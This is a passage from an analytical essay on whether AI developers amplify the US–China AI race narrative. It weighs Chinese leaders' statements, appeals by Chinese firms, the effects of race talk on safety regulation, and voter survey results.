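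Chinese leaders do talk about competition. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in October 2018 that China must occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". In April 2025 Xi called AI a "strategic technology" and urged officials to master advanced chips. Gao Wen, a prominent computer scientist, wrote in the party newspaper that AI was a "strategic commanding height" in competition between major powers.

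Abiri concludes that party leaders see AI as a zero-sum contest for national survival, but the quotations support only the weaker claim that they see it as an important field in which China must not depend on others. Xi also warned the 2025 meeting about AI's "unprecedented risks and challenges".

Some of China's actions look more competitive. Amadori and colleagues cite two examples, neither of which requires a government to believe in superintelligence: a plan by the state-owned Bank of China for 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of investment in AI and robotics, and reports that Beijing had told AI leaders to avoid traveling to the US.

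Kennedy (2025), in *AI Diplomacy in a Divided World*, points to an "AI-powered buildup" of the Chinese military and defends American chip controls as the right response. Such a buildup would be a good reason to keep advanced chips from the military, but it doesn't show that Beijing is trying to reach AGI first. A government could support the controls without believing that it is.

A secret program might not appear in public documents, just as an American newspaper reader in 1943 would have learned nothing about the original Manhattan Project. But a program to train the world's best models would need enormous data centers and many advanced chips, and American intelligence agencies would have a fair chance of noticing these. The agencies have not publicly reported finding such a program.

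The Lowy Institute describes Chinese laboratories as "doggedly in pursuit" of American ones, but says the contest has no clear end point and that the first country to reach superintelligence might not keep its monopoly for long.

### Chinese companies make similar appeals

Chinese leaders meet AI founders too. On January 20, 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang. On February 17, he was in the audience when Xi Jinping met leading entrepreneurs. According to state media, Xi talked mainly about confidence in private business, fair access to markets and unpaid bills. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi that earlier worries about China's lack of chips had eased. The meetings show that Beijing values these companies, but the published accounts don't mention a race to AGI. Those accounts are official summaries, a much poorer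 record than the transcript of a Senate hearing.

Some Chinese founders have asked Beijing for help using arguments similar to those of American lobbyists. In March 2015 Robin Li, the head of Baidu, proposed a state-backed "China Brain" project to a national advisory body and hoped the military would take part. In March 2024 Liu Qingfeng, the chairman of the speech-recognition company iFlytek and a member of China's legislature, called for a national plan for general AI. He said China should acknowledge how far behind it was and concentrate resources on catching up.

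Li made his proposal two years before Altman described a Chinese Manhattan Project to intelligence officials. Companies in both countries have evidently found appeals to national ambition useful when asking for money. Liu's appeal is harder to interpret because it may have been partly a reaction to US export restrictions on iFlytek, which began in 2019.

These examples weaken the claim that the race narrative, at least in its ordinary form, comes almost entirely from Americans. But they don't show that Chinese companies have persuaded Beijing of the strong version, which is absent from the AI+ Initiative.

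### Whether race talk weakens safety rules

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. The belief makes sense only if a lead gained through speed would last, if regulation slows developers substantially, and if the security gained by leading outweighs the added danger from less careful AI. Abiri disputes all three, arguing that leads disappear within months, clear rules can help companies plan, and dangerous abilities spread to everyone, including enemies.

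The first of these points is the strongest, since Chinese models have usually reached a given level within months. But it matters less to someone who accepts the strong race narrative and so expects leads to start growing once AI can do AI research. Abiri relies heavily on environmental rules for older industries as evidence that regulation can help innovation, and these may be a poor guide to AI.

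Politicians and investors have used the race with China to oppose regulation. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing, he said that America should beat China by innovating, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website with the claim that California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, would "let China take the lead on AI". But many of these people opposed regulation in general and would probably have opposed these rules even if China were not a competitor.

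Belief in a race hasn't always led to weaker rules. In October 2023 the Biden administration both tightened its chip controls on China and ordered American developers to report their safety tests. In 2025 the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws, and California passed a milder successor to SB 1047.

The government's words and actions on the AI race differed especially sharply in June 2026. At a Senate hearing on June 11, Jim Banks of Indiana said no contest mattered more to America's future than beating China in AI (Quaggin, 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said America couldn't afford to let China gain a technological edge. The next day, the Commerce Department issued the ban that took Anthropic's two best models offline.

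Some believers in the race think winning it would make AI safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would give America "room to maneuver", because it could use part of the lead to make its systems safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that the government would have to want to use the lead that way, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern about losing control of AI. Officials held up Anthropic's models for 19 days in 2026, about a tenth of a six-month lead, but they were worried about hacking, and Anthropic could keep developing its next model during the delay.

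### Whether it provokes China

Rendall and colleagues argue that America could talk China into a race that neither side would control. The loop of mutual reaction modeled earlier shows how. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American technology controls lead China to escalate and America responds with harsher measures. According to Phenomenal World (2025), America's chip limits were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

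Both are mainly about American restrictions rather than speeches. Chinese companies need to replace the chips they can't buy whether or not an American executive calls AI a race. Developers therefore probably provoke China most when they win tighter export controls, as Anthropic has tried to do, and much less when they use race language to ask for faster permits.

Xi called for China to master core AI technologies four years before the October 2022 controls, so those controls can't have started the drive for self-reliance. If the drive were mainly a reaction to American pressure, looser controls should have weakened it. Beijing's rejection of the H20 chip suggests that looser controls didn't have this effect, but one episode is not a good test, because Chinese leaders had good reason to expect that the same president or a later one would change the rules again.

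Race talk can also hurt people in China who favor caution. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when Trump's Action Plan came out. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting there pointed to the plan's opening line, that America is in a race for global dominance, and said it made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's account, but the effect is plausible, since American opponents of regulation say much the same about China.

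The United States and China have stayed in contact. In March 2026, American researchers met Chinese scholars at Fudan University to discuss regulating advanced AI, according to China Focus's *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. The two governments weren't coordinating their rules, but later in 2026 they were reportedly considering official talks on AI.

### The case for warning anyway

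Many people who worry about AI think the competition is real. The historian Niall Ferguson described two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers (Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). This is compatible with much of the critics' case, because two countries can compete recklessly without either planning to dominate the world. But a developer who tells officials that Chinese models are strong isn't making that up, since independent tests have found those models only months behind American ones.

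A developer would also be negligent to keep quiet about a serious danger. Anthropic had good reason to think Mythos could find thousands of flaws in important software. If it had said nothing because a warning might make officials think about competition with China, government agencies would have had less time to fix their systems. The critics would presumably accept this, since most of them want governments to take the dangers of AI more seriously.

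Developers could, however, warn about the dangers of AI without invoking a race with foreign adversaries. In July 2023 Dario Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that AI posed "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two or three years. On its own, that might have been an argument for pausing, but Amodei added that a pause would hand power to adversaries "who do not share our values". His warning concerned technology that Anthropic was building, whereas his claim about a pause was a prediction about foreign governments, on which he had no special expertise. That prediction ruled out pausing, the most obvious response to the danger.

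Even a warning that doesn't mention China can strengthen the race narrative. An official who learns that an American model can break into classified systems will naturally ask what happens when China has a model that can do the same. A developer can't prevent that question, but it can say how long it expects the American lead to last, what would help defenders, and how unsure it is about both.

### What surveys show about voters

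In *Artificial intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) surveyed 2,000 American adults, randomly giving them different arguments about an arms race with China and then asking about policy. Most of the arguments changed opinions little, but one cut support for investing in military AI by 27%, according to GovAI's chapter on the experiment, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that anyone warning about an arms race needs to explain the trade-offs between policies.

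In 2018, Brookings found a larger shift in the other direction. Support for developing AI for warfare rose from 30% to 45% when respondents were told that adversaries were already doing so. However, Brookings compared answers to two questions rather than running a randomized experiment, and the questions concerned weapons, where matching a rival is a familiar idea.

Newer polls make people choose between safety and the lead:

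| Survey | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings, 2018 | Adult internet users | 30% for military AI, or 45% if adversaries are developing it |
| Zhang and Dafoe, 2019 | 2,000 adults | Most arms race messages had little effect |
| Change Research, March 2025 | 2,299 registered voters | A majority for stricter rules, even if American companies became less competitive |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Voters | A majority for stricter rules, even if China might take the lead |

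*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, from Change Research, found that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it in 2026, even when warned about China. A March 2026 poll also found that guardrails were more popular than beating China (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). A coalition of creative organizations that campaigns for such guardrails paid for the March poll.

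RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reported that the public's view of AI leadership broadly matched the White House's talk of a race for dominance. This doesn't contradict the other polls, because a voter can want America to lead and still want safety rules more.

These results may not carry over to officials. A survey respondent reads one message and answers a minute later, while an official hears about China every week from people on several sides. Officials also know more, which should make a single briefing less persuasive. But underestimating China may end an official's career, a personal risk that voters don't face. Officials could therefore be harder or easier to persuade than voters, and it would be better to test this directly than to guess.

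### What would count as amplification

The public record contains some observations that bear on whether developers made officials believe in the race, or act on it, more strongly:

| Observation | Counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Officials use a developer's new evidence about China and then act | For | The White House memo on distillation |
| Officials repeat developers' claims without the caveats | For | Senators on AI's benefits, but not yet clearly on China |
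| Officials used the same race language before hearing from the developer | Against | Trump's order of January 2025 |
| Officials reject the developer's account | Against | The response to Altman's 2017 pitch |
| Officials restrict American models after a warning | Against | The limits on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 |
| Race talk continues when developers ask for restraint | Against | Trump in September 2026 |

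In September 2026, when AI executives were calling for regulation, Trump played down the idea of a slowdown and declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" His belief in the race clearly no longer depended on what developers were telling him that month, though they may have helped form it years earlier.

The Trump administration hasn't fully adopted the developers' version of the race. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks defined winning as having the world run on American technology, which is much closer to Nvidia's view than to Anthropic's. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China as a sign that the government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race.

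Researchers could get better evidence by comparing officials before and after a briefing. If members of Congress who met a developer began to describe AI as a race more often than similar members who didn't, that would suggest that briefings strengthen the race narrative. However, developers choose whom to brief, and may pick people who are already becoming more worried about China. Researchers could avoid this problem by randomly assigning congressional staff to receive either a developer's account of Chinese progress or an independent one, then asking both groups how urgently America needs to act.
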